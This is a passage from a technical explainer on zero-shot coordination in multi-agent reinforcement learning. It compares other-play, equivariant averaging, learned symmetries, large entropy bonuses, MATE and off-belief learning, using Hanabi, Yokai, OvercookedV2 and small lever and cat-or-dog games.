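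Suppose the first agent's permutation shows it red cards as blue, and the second agent's shows it red cards as green. When the first agent names blue, the program converts this to a red hint in the game, and the second agent sees a green one. In the next game, the second agent may see the same hint as white. Whatever colour the first agent names, its partner is equally likely to see any of the five, so the agents can't develop a code in which blue means one thing and green another.

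The grounded information in a hint survives the shuffling, because the hint still points to the same cards for both agents. Agents can also still draw inferences from the state of the stacks. Each agent's view stays consistent within a game, so if the named colour is the one whose stack needs a 3 next, both can see that, whatever they call the colour.

Hu and colleagues compare this to domain randomisation, in which engineers vary irrelevant features during training so that a system doesn't come to depend on them. For example, an object detector should work from any camera angle. In other-play, the feature that varies is how the partner names the colours. The learning algorithm itself can stay the same, so Hu and colleagues could add other-play to SAD directly. They trained twelve agents in each condition, using the same four network shapes and three seeds as for plain SAD:

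| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

With the levers, the safe choice gives up a tenth of the reward, but in Hanabi other-play barely lowered self-play scores. Agents that couldn't use private colour codes scored within 0.04 points of those that could, so the codes were evidently not necessary for a good score. The agents trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task of predicting whether cards are playable also had no conspicuous outlier, since leaving out the worst one raises their average by less than half a point.

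Muglich and colleagues found that plain SAD agents lost all three lives in 87.2% of cross-play games, and those trained with other-play in 30.8%. They score such games as zero. They report the same averages as Hu and colleagues, 2.52 and 15.32, so both papers seem to score cross-play this way, although Hu and colleagues let teams that included a human keep their points. On that basis, the games that the teams survived averaged about 20 points for SAD and 22 for SAD with other-play, so other-play helped mainly by preventing total losses.

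SAD with other-play scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. The simplest networks, with one ordinary layer before the memory layers and no shortcut connection, cooperated almost perfectly with each other. As the networks grew more complicated, Hu and colleagues saw different strategies emerge and cross-play scores fall.

Part of the gap exists because the agents didn't fully learn to treat the colours alike. Training on shuffled games encourages this, but the network's design doesn't guarantee it. Muglich and colleagues tested this by showing a trained network each situation under ten different colour permutations, translating its answers back and averaging them. Averaging wouldn't change a fully equivariant policy, because its translated answers would all be the same, but it raised the other-play agents' cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48 and cut the share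 of lost games to 24.6%. This closed only a small part of the gap, though ten of the 120 permutations may not be enough to remove all of the asymmetry. Averaging raised the score of plain SAD agents only from 2.52 to 3.61, probably because their answers differed so much between permutations that the average was close to random play.

Other-play no longer holds the record in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues reached a two-player cross-play score of 24.45 with a large entropy bonus and no relabelling. With a smaller bonus, the same program scored 15.45, about as well as SAD with other-play.

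### Conventions that survive the shuffling

The worst partner among the SAD agents trained with other-play used every colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours can't remove this convention, because the rule stays the same when red and blue change places. The permutations changed only the colours, not the positions of cards in the hand, so the agent's training partner understood the signal under every permutation.

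Another SAD agent with other-play used colour hints differently. Hu and colleagues found, from its response grid and from playing with it, that it tended to name a colour to tell the partner to keep a card, or to help identify a card in combination with a later rank hint. Experienced human players don't usually do this, but it is easy to understand. Like "play the fifth card", this convention treats all colours alike, so other-play doesn't rule it out. When the two agents play together, one names a colour to protect a valuable card, and the other plays whatever is in its fifth position.

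Other-play does not restrict rank hints. The rules give each rank a different role, so swapping ranks is not a symmetry of Hanabi, and training does not shuffle them. Two runs could still attach different actions to the five rank hints. Other-play can also leave in place codes that depend on the state of the table. Agents could agree that naming the colour of the tallest stack means "discard your oldest card". Both players can see which stack is tallest under their own colour names, so the code works under any permutation of the colours, but a stranger would have no reason to guess it.

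Other-play therefore removes only conventions that depend on which colour is which. Those conventions were a large part of the problem for SAD agents, judging by the rise from 2.52 to 15.32. The auxiliary task seems to have helped with some of the rest.

### Changing the program as well as the seed

All of these Hanabi agents came from one team's code. In the game of Yokai, Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores for an other-play program were almost the same between versions (4.85) as within versions (4.89).

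Yokai is a cooperative game in which players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a computer version. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards and moves one card. The player then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up on top of a card. Hint cards can show several colours and don't have to be truthful. Instead of taking a turn, a player can end the game. If the colours are correctly grouped at that point, the team gets 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned over but not placed, and 1 for each one placed correctly, and loses 1 for each one placed incorrectly. Most of the reward comes from stopping early, so players have to trust what they infer from each other's moves. An average score of 4.89 is slightly less than the 5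 points for a single face-down hint card.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues apply other-play by permuting the colours and rotating the board by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Permuting the colours alone wouldn't stop agents from, for example, always gathering cards on the left side of the board. With nine cards in three colours, each agent gets one of 3! × 4 = 24 views. They still found a persistent gap between self-play and cross-play in this game, both for other-play and for methods that do almost perfectly in Hanabi.

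Wolski and colleagues' 22 versions produced 176 policies. The versions differed in the type and depth of the network, how its starting weights were set, whether the learning rate fell over time, and other details known to affect PPO, the underlying learning algorithm. The eleven versions they dropped for weak play averaged below 5 points in self-play and included all those whose networks had no memory. For the remaining eleven, the 95% confidence intervals were 4.61 to 5.17 within versions and 4.75 to 4.94 between versions. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a real difference of about 0.3 points in either direction would still fit the data.

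The small difference means only that a partner from another version was no harder to play with than a partner from another seed. The agents may have cooperated poorly with both. The result also may not apply to the Hanabi agents above, which learned by Q-learning, a different kind of algorithm. Their cross-play scores did depend on the shape of the network.

Wolski and colleagues varied only details of PPO, not of other-play itself. Two independent teams would also have to choose which symmetries to include. Ruhdorfer and colleagues chose colours and rotations as the most salient ones, because listing every symmetry of a complex game is generally impractical. Another team might add reflections of the board, which also seem to leave the rules of Yokai unchanged. Its agents could then no longer use conventions that distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise. Agents trained without reflections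 still could, so the two teams' agents might misinterpret each other's moves.

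## Unknown symmetries and equally good solutions

Designers using other-play look for the policy that scores best with a randomly relabelled partner. They need a list of the game's symmetries to do this, and the method doesn't determine which policy to choose if several tie for best. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated the problem of ties with a two-lever game.

In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two identical levers. They gain a point if they pull the same lever and lose a point if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

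In the first round the players can only choose at random, so they match half the time. If they don't match, they have to guess again, because Treutlein and colleagues also count swapping the players as a symmetry, so nothing determines which player should change levers. If they match, the levers are no longer interchangeable, because both players have just pulled the same one. They can then score a point with certainty, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

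A team of repeaters averages 0 in the first round. In the second round, it earns 1 if it matched in the first, which happens half the time, and averages 0 otherwise, so its average total is ½. A team of switchers also averages ½, and no policy does better under other-play. But when a repeater plays with a switcher, they miss in the second round whenever they matched in the first, so they average −½. If half of all training runs produce repeaters and half produce switchers, pairs of agents from different runs average 0.

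*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with three levers, in which the tie disappears. After a match, the two unused levers are interchangeable, so only repeating is safe. After a miss, exactly one lever remains that neither player has pulled, and both can choose it.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between equally good policies may explain the eight-point gap between self-play and cross-play that remained in Hanabi after Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD. This would fit the two agents that used a colour hint differently, one to mean "play your fifth card" and the other "keep this card". But such policies need not be exactly tied, since one run may have stopped short of the best solution.

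### Agreeing on a tie-breaker

Treutlein and colleagues use their definition of the designers' task, in which each designer trains on a randomly renumbered copy of the game, to ask whether another learning rule could do better. They call this task the label-free coordination problem. With two players, designer i applies the agreed learning rule σ to a copy Dᵢ and obtains a joint policy π⁽ⁱ⁾, which a map fᵢ translates back into the original labels. The first designer's agent takes the first seat and the second designer's agent the second, so the rule is worth

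U(σ) = E[ J( f₁(π⁽¹⁾)₁, f₂(π⁽²⁾)₂ ) ]

E averages over the renumberings and the randomness of training. The problem is to find the σ with the highest U, or with the highest average U over a set of games if the designers don't know which game their agents will play.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that the highest possible U equals the best score under the other-play objective, which is ½ in the two-lever game. Plain other-play can fall short of this maximum because it allows any mixture of repeaters and switchers. To fix this, they have each designer train several policies with other-play, rate them with a tie-breaking function that all the designers share, and keep the highest-rated one. This rule reaches the maximum, and no designer can gain by being the only one to abandon it.

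The rating must not depend on labels, or the designers would give the same policy different ratings. In the experiments, a neural network with random, untrained weights turns the record of each game into a number, and a policy's rating is the average of these numbers over the games it plays. Before the network receives a record, a program replaces the first lever with 0 and the next new lever with 1. A team that matches and repeats then produces 0, 0, and a team that matches and switches produces 0, 1, whichever lever came first.

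For the method to work, the function must give equivalent policies the same rating and have a single winner in every game. Each designer must also train enough policies to find that winner. If repeaters and switchers are equally common, a designer who trains only two policies has a one in four chance of missing the preferred kind. With 32 policies to choose from, Treutlein and colleagues' agents came close to the theoretical maximum.

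However, the designers also have to use the same random weights in the rating network. Treutlein and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the label-free problem. Zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out arbitrary agreements, but the best solution to this problem is an arbitrary agreement about how to break ties. Some tie-breakers would be less arbitrary. For example, a preference for simple policies could favour repeating over switching.

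In other games, no tie-breaker gives a sensible answer. Treutlein and colleagues' second example adds a third round with a task for player one only, which makes the players distinguishable. After a miss, one designated player can now switch levers while the other stays. Other-play finds these policies, but which player switches is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues think it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random again, but no optimal solution to the label-free problem does that, because choosing at random scores lower.

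They propose instead that designers share only high-level ideas, not random seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a formal definition to later work.

### Building known symmetries into the network

The second problem is that someone has to supply the symmetries and can easily miss some. In one kitchen of OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked with hidden information, only one cook sees the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the first cook's actions. The OvercookedV2 paper applied other-play by swapping the two recipe ingredients, and its agents averaged 47 points in cross-play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) used the same swap but centred each agent's view on the agent itself, and the average rose to 116.8. With the original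 view, which showed where in the kitchen everything was, the agents had developed conventions tied to fixed positions, which swapping ingredients did not prevent.

Even with a complete list, other-play only encourages an agent to treat interchangeable things alike. In 2022, Muglich and colleagues built this requirement into the network, using the same averaging over colour permutations that slightly improved finished other-play agents. For a network ψ and a set G of relabellings, the averaged network is

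S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ ψ(g x)

The sum runs over every relabelling g in G, x is the situation, and g⁻¹ translates the answer back. This guarantees equivariance only if G is a group, meaning that combining any two relabellings in G, or undoing one, gives a relabelling that is also in G. Relabelling x then only reorders the terms in the sum. A random handful of colour permutations would not form a group.

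All 120 colour permutations form a group, but running the network 120 times for every move would take a lot of computation. Muglich and colleagues therefore used smaller groups, one of five permutations that rotate the order of the colours and one of ten that rotate or reverse it. They trained agents with other-play restricted to one of these groups and applied the averaging afterwards. Cross-play scores in Hanabi were 15.45 with five permutations and 16.08 with ten, compared with 15.32 for ordinary other-play. The standard errors were between 0.4 and 0.7 points, so the scores are hard to tell apart. The share of games that ended with all lives lost fell more clearly, from 30.8% with ordinary other-play to 24.3% with five permutations and 19.7% with ten.

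Averaging the answers of already trained other-play agents had given 16.48, so training with the smaller groups brought no extra benefit. The method also can't resolve ties, because repeating, switching and playing entirely at random are all equivariant.

### Learning which policies are interchangeable

*Expected Return Symmetries* replaces the list of symmetries with a search for relabellings that preserve the score. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that, when both players apply it, turns every best self-play policy into another. The definition covers only policies that give every action a nonzero probability, weighted exponentially by the action's expected return. Otherwise, a relabelling could scramble an agent's behaviour in situations that good teams never reach.

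Every ordinary symmetry meets this definition, but so do some other relabellings. Suppose two players can match on either of two actions, and one match scores a point immediately while the other scores it a step later. Swapping the actions changes the rules, so it is not a symmetry of the game. But both matches give the same total score, and players from teams that settled on different matches can't work together.

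In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues had each agent's program first train six self-play policies and freeze them. The program then swapped two actions, such as two hints, and trained a small network to relabel the observations so that the frozen teams would still score well. It repeated this for 64 random swaps, kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score, and used them for other-play in place of the colour permutations. Five agents went through the whole procedure independently:

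| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With other-play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Learned relabellings worked much better than the correct list of colour permutations, presumably because they also exposed agents to partners whose conventions were unrelated to colour. But the resulting score of 21.64 is slightly below the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues reached with colour permutations and an auxiliary task.

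Learned relabellings were less successful in OvercookedV2. In a different kitchen from the one above, they raised cross-play scores from 6.74 to 15.8 points but cut self-play scores from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two shrank mainly because the agents now did badly with their own training partners. The method doesn't solve the two-lever game either, because a relabelling applies to both rounds at once and so can't turn a repeater into a switcher.

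### A large entropy bonus

Entropy regularisation, which means training with an entropy bonus, needs no list of symmetries, given or learned. The entropy of an agent's choice is

Ent(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. As before, α is the weight of the bonus.

Forkel and colleagues prove their theorem about large entropy bonuses for any game with a fixed maximum length and finitely many states, actions and observations. For any α above a threshold α′, the pulls of the rewards and the entropy bonus balance at exactly one joint policy, and training reaches it from every starting point. This policy is equivariant under all the game's symmetries, because relabelling a balance point by a symmetry also gives a balance point, and there is only one.

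The theorem covers only the idealised learning described earlier, which uses a table of adjustable numbers and infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for ordinary steps with noisy estimates of the gradient. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now state the claim only as a conjecture.

The theorem covers a bonus that rewards only the randomness of the present choice, as in standard PPO. Another common version also rewards agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later. Suppose that if two robots swerve the same way, they get an extra move with ten options, none of which has any effect. The second bonus rewards them for agreeing on a side, because the extra move gives them another chance to act randomly, so a larger bonus makes a private convention more attractive.

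At the balance point, an agent is most likely to choose the action that earns the most with a partner who also acts fairly randomly. In the robots' game, swerving either way earns (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = ⅓ on average against a fully random partner, and slowing down earns 1. The agents therefore prefer to slow down, and if they always take their most probable action after training, they slow down every time. Forkel and colleagues' runs stopped breaking the symmetry somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2.

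But the best choice with a random partner can be wrong with a competent one. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 3 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. The best equivariant policy is to always choose the third action. With a random partner, though, the first two actions each earn 1 point on average and the third earns ⅔. Agents trained with a large bonus therefore choose between the first two at random and average 1.5 points. A large bonus also fails in the game with ten levers, because the agents avoid the odd lever, which is worth least with a random partner but is the only one that strangers could agree on.

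The same thing can happen when sharing information uses up many points. In a guessing game about a cat or a dog, one player can give up some of the team's points to show the animal to a partner, who earns the team 10 points with a correct guess. When showing the animal took 3 points, agents trained with a large bonus learned to do it. When it took 8, they opted out, even though showing the animal would have left the team with 2 points and opting out earned only 1. With a bonus large enough to prevent private codes, the partner acted too randomly for the information to be worth 8 points.

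### The best cross-play scores in Hanabi

None of these failures appeared in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained independent PPO with entropy weights of 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. They used two kinds of network with memory, one of which processes public information separately from the cards in other players' hands. Each cell gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score:

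| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus (0.01) | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| Large bonus | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| Large bonus, split network | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
| Off-belief learning, their version | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | – | – |

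In cross-play, Forkel and colleagues' best two-player batches of runs averaged between 24.45 and 24.48, and their best three-player batch averaged 24.55. The earlier records were 24.30 for two players, from a 2022 extension of off-belief learning, and 23.02 for three. Forkel and colleagues list no competing results for four and five players. Benintendi and colleagues still called their method the state of the art in 2026. Two-player scores have little room to improve, since some deals make a perfect 25 impossible.

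The entropy method performs only slightly better than off-belief learning, but it is simpler and needs less computation. One two-player run took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning. Designers also don't have to agree on the exact weight of the entropy bonus, because agents trained with different weights cooperated almost perfectly as long as the weights were high and close together.

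They may have to agree on other settings. During training, PPO estimates how good an action was partly from the rewards that followed and partly from a second network's predictions. Forkel and colleagues kept the entropy weight at 0.05 but made training rely somewhat more on the predictions. Two-player cross-play fell from 24.48 to 16.18, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. They suggest that errors in the predictions can favour one of several interchangeable actions, which starts a private convention despite the entropy bonus.

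Scores with a small bonus are also unreliable. Two batches of four runs at a weight of 0.01, apparently with the same settings, averaged 15.45 and 22.78 in cross-play. At 0.05, the corresponding batches averaged 24.45 and 24.48.

### Letting agents settle the choice during play

All these methods stop agents from favouring one of several interchangeable options, but some games require agents to favour one. In Benintendi and colleagues' Card Alignment Game, two players see five cards and score a point if both pick the same one. They first have seven steps in which they can point at cards, but neither sees where the other points. Other-play shuffles the colours and positions so that no card stands out, and its agents matched no more often than chance, one time in five, even with their training partners. Large entropy bonuses didn't raise cross-play scores above chance either. Ordinary self-play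 agents always matched their training partners but did no better than chance with strangers.

People might solve this problem by looking at a card and watching where the other person looks. MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), a method by Benintendi and colleagues, gives agents a similar signal. Each agent's network computes an attention map, which shows how heavily the network weights each part of the image. At every step, an agent receives its partner's map from the step before. Training uses other-play, so the program translates this map from the partner's shuffled view into the agent's own.

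Agents could still develop a private code for this channel, for example by attending to an empty corner as a signal. MATE therefore adds a training penalty that ties attention to objects. A detector, needed only during training, lists the relevant objects, and the program adds up how much attention agent i gives to each object e at step t, written pᵢ(e). It compares this with a target qⱼ(e), which gives most weight to the objects that partner j attends to soonest from that step on. The penalty is

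L = −(1/2T) Σ qⱼ(e) log pᵢ(e)

summed over both agents, all T steps and all objects. It is lowest when each agent looks at what its partner is about to look at.

In the card game, MATE agents matched 87.2% of the time with their training partners and 82.3% with agents from other runs. Comparing MATE with other-play is not entirely fair, because MATE adds a communication channel to a game that had none. But the channel alone was not enough. Without the penalty, agents that could see each other's attention still did no better than chance. Without other-play, agents matched every time in self-play but only at chance in cross-play, so they had turned the channel into another private code.

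Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must reach the same apple together to collect it, and in the OvercookedV2 kitchen with the hidden recipe. In the foraging game, MATE scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for plain PPO. Cross-play scores in the kitchen were closer together:

| Training method | Cross-play in OvercookedV2 | Standard error |
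|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 104.2 | 17.8 |
| Other-play | 116.8 | 10.9 |
| PPO with the best entropy weight | 125.3 | 14.4 |
| MATE | 132.2 | 3.0 |

Each method had twelve seeds, and each seed was used in only one pairing, so these averages come from six pairs of agents. MATE's lead over the best entropy weight is smaller than the standard error of that weight's average. MATE had little overlap to use in this kitchen, because the agents' fields of view overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps, and the shared area in those steps averaged 11 of the 50 squares that each agent could see. Benintendi and colleagues did not test MATE with people, who could not receive an attention map in this form and would need another way to show an agent where they were looking.

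## The cat-or-dog game: off-belief learning

Other-play and large entropy bonuses make a partner's signals unreliable during training, so agents have less reason to build a code from them. Off-belief learning instead changes how an agent interprets its partner's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues explain the method with a two-player guessing game in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021).

Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can turn on a light, leave it off, remove the barrier for a 5-point penalty, or opt out, which ends the game with 1 point for the team. If she doesn't opt out, Bob sees whether the light is on, or sees the animal if the barrier is gone. He can then name an animal, which adds 10 points if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong, or opt out for 0.5 points.

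| What the players do | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Alice signals with the light, and Bob uses the same code | 10 |
| Alice signals with the light, and Bob uses the opposite code | −10 |
| Alice removes the barrier, and Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice opts out | 1 |
| Alice uses the light, and Bob opts out | 0.5 |

Using the light loses no points, but the rules don't assign it a meaning. In ten self-play runs, every pair of training partners learned to use it. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half of the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10, so strangers averaged roughly zero. They would have done better if Alice had opted out at once, and better still if she had removed the barrier. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), which uses the game to test language models, also treats removing the barrier as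 the best strategy for strangers.

Off-belief learning finds this strategy without a list of symmetries. Other-play would find it too if someone specified that "on" and "off" are interchangeable. A relabelled partner would then misread the light half the time, so signalling would be worth 0 on average.

### Reading past actions as random

In self-play, Bob's best response to the light depends on how Alice uses it, and Alice's best use of the light depends on how Bob responds. The same loop turned an accidental tilt into a code in the game with hints A and B. Off-belief learning breaks the loop by fixing in advance what Bob assumes about Alice's past actions.

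The method starts from a base policy π₀, which usually picks actions at random, and produces a new policy π₁ for both players. The subscripts number successive policies, not players. At every turn, an agent acts on the assumption that all past actions came from π₀ and that all players will follow π₁ from now on. The assumption about the past is deliberately false, since the partner has been following π₁ all along.

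Let τ be everything a player has seen and done so far, and h the full history of the game, including what is hidden from that player. The belief B_π₀(h | τ) is the probability of h given τ if everyone had played π₀. The value of the player's position is then

V_π₀→π₁(τ) = Σ_h B_π₀(h | τ) V_π₁(h)

where V_π₁(h) is the return the team can expect from h onwards if everyone plays π₁. Hu and colleagues call this value counterfactual because it joins a past that didn't happen to the future that the agents expect. The value of taking action a is

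Q_π₀→π₁(a | τ) = Σ_h B_π₀(h | τ) [ R(s, a) + E V_π₁(h′) ]

Here s is the current state, R the immediate reward and h′ the history after the action, and E averages over chance. The new policy chooses actions according to these values:

π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q_π₀→π₁(a | τ) / T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_π₀→π₁(a′ | τ) / T)

T is a temperature. The closer it is to zero, the more reliably the agent takes the action with the highest value.

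In the cat-or-dog game, a random Alice takes each of her four actions with probability ¼, whichever animal she sees. If Bob finds the light on, he therefore calculates

P(dog | on) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼) = ½

A guess is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 and opting out is worth 0.5, so Bob opts out. With a temperature of 0.1, he does so 98.7% of the time. The same calculation applies when the light is off. If the barrier is gone, Bob sees the animal, so he names it and earns 10 whatever he assumes about Alice.

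Alice assumes Bob will act this way. She therefore expects 0.5 points from the light, 1 from opting out and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. In the experiment, agents from all ten runs did this and scored 5 both with their training partners and with strangers. By the same calculation, Alice would still remove the barrier if doing so deducted 8 points, the penalty at which Forkel and colleagues' agents with a large entropy bonus opted out.

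Hu and colleagues call a policy grounded if it relies only on grounded information. Players who follow such a policy can still communicate. Alice gives up 5 points solely to inform Bob, and she can count on him to understand because the rules guarantee what he will see.

### Best responses to a random partner

Behavioural game theory has two older methods that also start from random play. In k-level reasoning, each player responds only to the level below, while in a cognitive hierarchy each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Both use a single assumption for the partner's past and future actions, whereas off-belief learning uses a separate assumption for each.

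In the cat-or-dog game, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options, even when he can see the animal. Using the light is therefore worth (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17 points to her, and removing the barrier is worth 5 points less. So she opts out for 1 point, as the level-1 agents did in the experiment.

Hu and colleagues report that agents at higher levels adopted arbitrary light codes without ever learning to remove the barrier. This is a little surprising, because a level-1 Bob has practised with an Alice who sometimes removed the barrier, so a level-2 Alice ought to discover that Bob can name an animal he sees. The explanation may be that a level-2 Bob practises with an Alice who always opts out, so he never gets a turn. Training then doesn't determine how he reads the light, and a later Alice can adapt to whatever he happens to do.

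In Hanabi, an agent that expects a random partner has little reason to give hints. Cui, Hu and colleagues found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that level-1 agents trained with random partners scored less than 5 points with each other. Level-1 agents trained with off-belief learning score almost 21.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove four theorems for games of limited length in which only one player acts at a time.

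The first result is that each base policy leads to exactly one new policy, for any temperature above zero. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At Bob's turn in the cat-or-dog game, the value of each option depends only on the payoffs and his belief about the animal. Both are fixed in advance, and the formula for π₁ turns the values into a single set of probabilities, with equal shares for tied options. Bob's policy then determines the values of Alice's options, and therefore her policy. In a longer game, the same argument continues back to the opening move. The calculation doesn't use the random starting weights. The proof would not work for self-play, because Bob's belief would depend on how Alice had learned to act earlier in the game, which the calculation hasn't reached yet.

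Two designers who agree on the base policy and the temperature will therefore arrive at the same π₁, and their agents will score as well together as they do with copies of themselves. The theorem also explains why the method needs no list of symmetries. Relabelling a game by one of its symmetries doesn't change a uniformly random policy, so it can't change the unique policy derived from it either.

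According to the second theorem, π₁ is at least as good in self-play as π₀, apart from a small loss:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max T / e

where t_max is the largest possible number of turns and e ≈ 2.718. The loss arises because an agent with a temperature above zero sometimes takes an inferior action. With two turns and a temperature of 0.1, it is at most 0.07 points.

The third theorem is about applying the method repeatedly, with each new policy as the next base. If this process reaches a policy that no longer changes, then at any point in the game, no player can gain more than t_max T / e by being the only one to depart from it.

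The fourth theorem is that if the base policy ignores private information, π₁ approaches an optimal grounded policy as the temperature falls to zero. The base policy doesn't have to be uniformly random. If Alice turned on the light nine times out of ten for either animal, Bob's belief would also stay at 50/50.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) points out that random play in Hanabi doesn't quite meet this condition. A hint has to match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand. A hand with a red 1, two blue 1s and two blue 2s allows four hints, and a hand with five different colours and ranks allows ten. A player who picks a legal hint at random is more likely to name red for the first hand than for the second, so the hint reveals a little about the other cards. The effect is small. In simulations with such a player, plays failed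 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information.

### When both players act at once

The method can't prevent private conventions if the players make a single choice at the same moment. Suppose there are two identical levers, and the players score a point if they both pull the same one. There are no past actions to reinterpret, so the formulas reduce to ordinary self-play. Some runs will settle on one lever and some on the other.

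Hu and colleagues solve this by having the players choose in order and hiding the first choice from the second player until both have chosen. The second player then assumes that the first chose at random, which makes the result unique again, though it may not be good. In the game with ten levers, the odd lever is worth least with a random partner, so at a low temperature the second player would choose at random among the other nine. The first player would do best to choose among them too, and the pair would average 0.11, compared with 0.9 under other-play.

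The order can also affect what the agents learn. When two robots have to pass each other, the one that moves second assumes a random partner and slows down. The other robot then scores 1 whatever it does. Designers would have to agree on which robot counts as second.

### Imagined hands in Hanabi

Hanabi has far too many possible histories for an exact calculation. One could approximate it by letting random agents play up to some turn, then switching to π₁ and training only on what follows. But random agents soon lose all their lives, so training would rarely cover the positions that good players reach.

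Hu and colleagues therefore train a neural network, the belief model, on games between agents that follow the base policy. The network learns to predict a player's own hand, one card at a time from the oldest to the newest, from what that player has seen. The agents then learn as follows:

1. They play a game with their current policy. The player whose turn it is chooses an action.
2. The belief model draws a possible hand for that player, and the program makes a copy of the game with this hand in place of the real one.
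3. The program carries out the action in the copy and lets the partner respond there, using the current policy.
4. It adds the rewards from both moves to the estimated value of the player's best action on the next turn. The sum becomes the training target for the action chosen in step 1.

In symbols, the target is

G = r′ₜ + r′ₜ₊₁ + max_a Q(a | τ′ₜ₊₂)

where the primes mark what happens in the copy. Training reduces the squared difference between G and the network's own estimate, Q(aₜ | τₜ). The real game meanwhile goes on with the real cards.

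Based only on the literal content of the hint, the lone red card from the first turn of a game is playable with probability 3/10. By now the partner may be hinting mostly at playable cards, so in the real games the card is nearly always a 1. But the belief model was trained on random players, whose red hints show only that the card is red. It therefore makes the card a red 1 in about three of every ten copies, and the play fails in the other seven. From these copies, the agent learns the value of playing the card given only the hint's literal content.

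According to Hu and colleagues, self-play agents given the grounded beliefs as an extra input would still develop conventions, and the input would lose its meaning.

### What Hanabi players can do without conventions

Hu and colleagues trained four levels. Level 1 used random play as its base, and each later level used the policy from the level before. They scored a game as zero if the team lost all its lives. For comparison, they trained other-play agents on the same kind of network, with the auxiliary task from the other-play paper. Each cell gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score:

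| Method | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 / 21.77 | 23.98 / 17.36 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 / 20.85 | 20.52 / 20.41 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 / 23.24 | 22.71 / 22.50 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 / 23.68 | 23.19 / 22.85 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 / 23.76 | 23.38 / 23.02 |

The two-player results come from five runs per level and the three-player results from ten. In three-player cross-play, all three agents came from different runs, which was especially hard for the other-play agents.

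Level 1 agents show how well a team can play Hanabi using only the literal content of hints. They scored almost 21 of 25 points, even though there are too few hints to identify every card. The best self-play agents in the same study averaged about 24.3, so conventions of any kind seem to add three or four points in the two-player game.

Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28%, but in the games that Hu and colleagues inspected, these cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Early in the game, for example, almost any 1 can start a stack. If the red and green stacks have both reached 2, a card that must be either a red 3 or a green 3 is also playable.

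The agents also hinted so freely that the team was often short of hint tokens. Late in the game, they sometimes gambled on a card they knew nothing about, but only when they had more than one life left. Such gambles are consistent with a grounded policy, since the odds that a new card is playable follow from the visible cards.

A level-1 agent also can't adopt the convention that survived colour shuffling in other-play, in which any colour hint meant "play your fifth card". It interprets hints as if they came from a random partner, so from a hint that leaves out the fifth card it learns only what colour that card isn't. Fukushima and colleagues later checked the released agents against exact probabilities and found that level-1 plays failed only 1.6 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal information, compared with 21.7 points at level 5.

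### What each further level adds

A level-2 agent interprets its partner's actions as if they came from a level-1 agent. A level-1 agent takes good actions when it can and shares useful facts, so its choices carry information. For instance, if it passes up a move that looks good, it probably knows something that makes the move worse.

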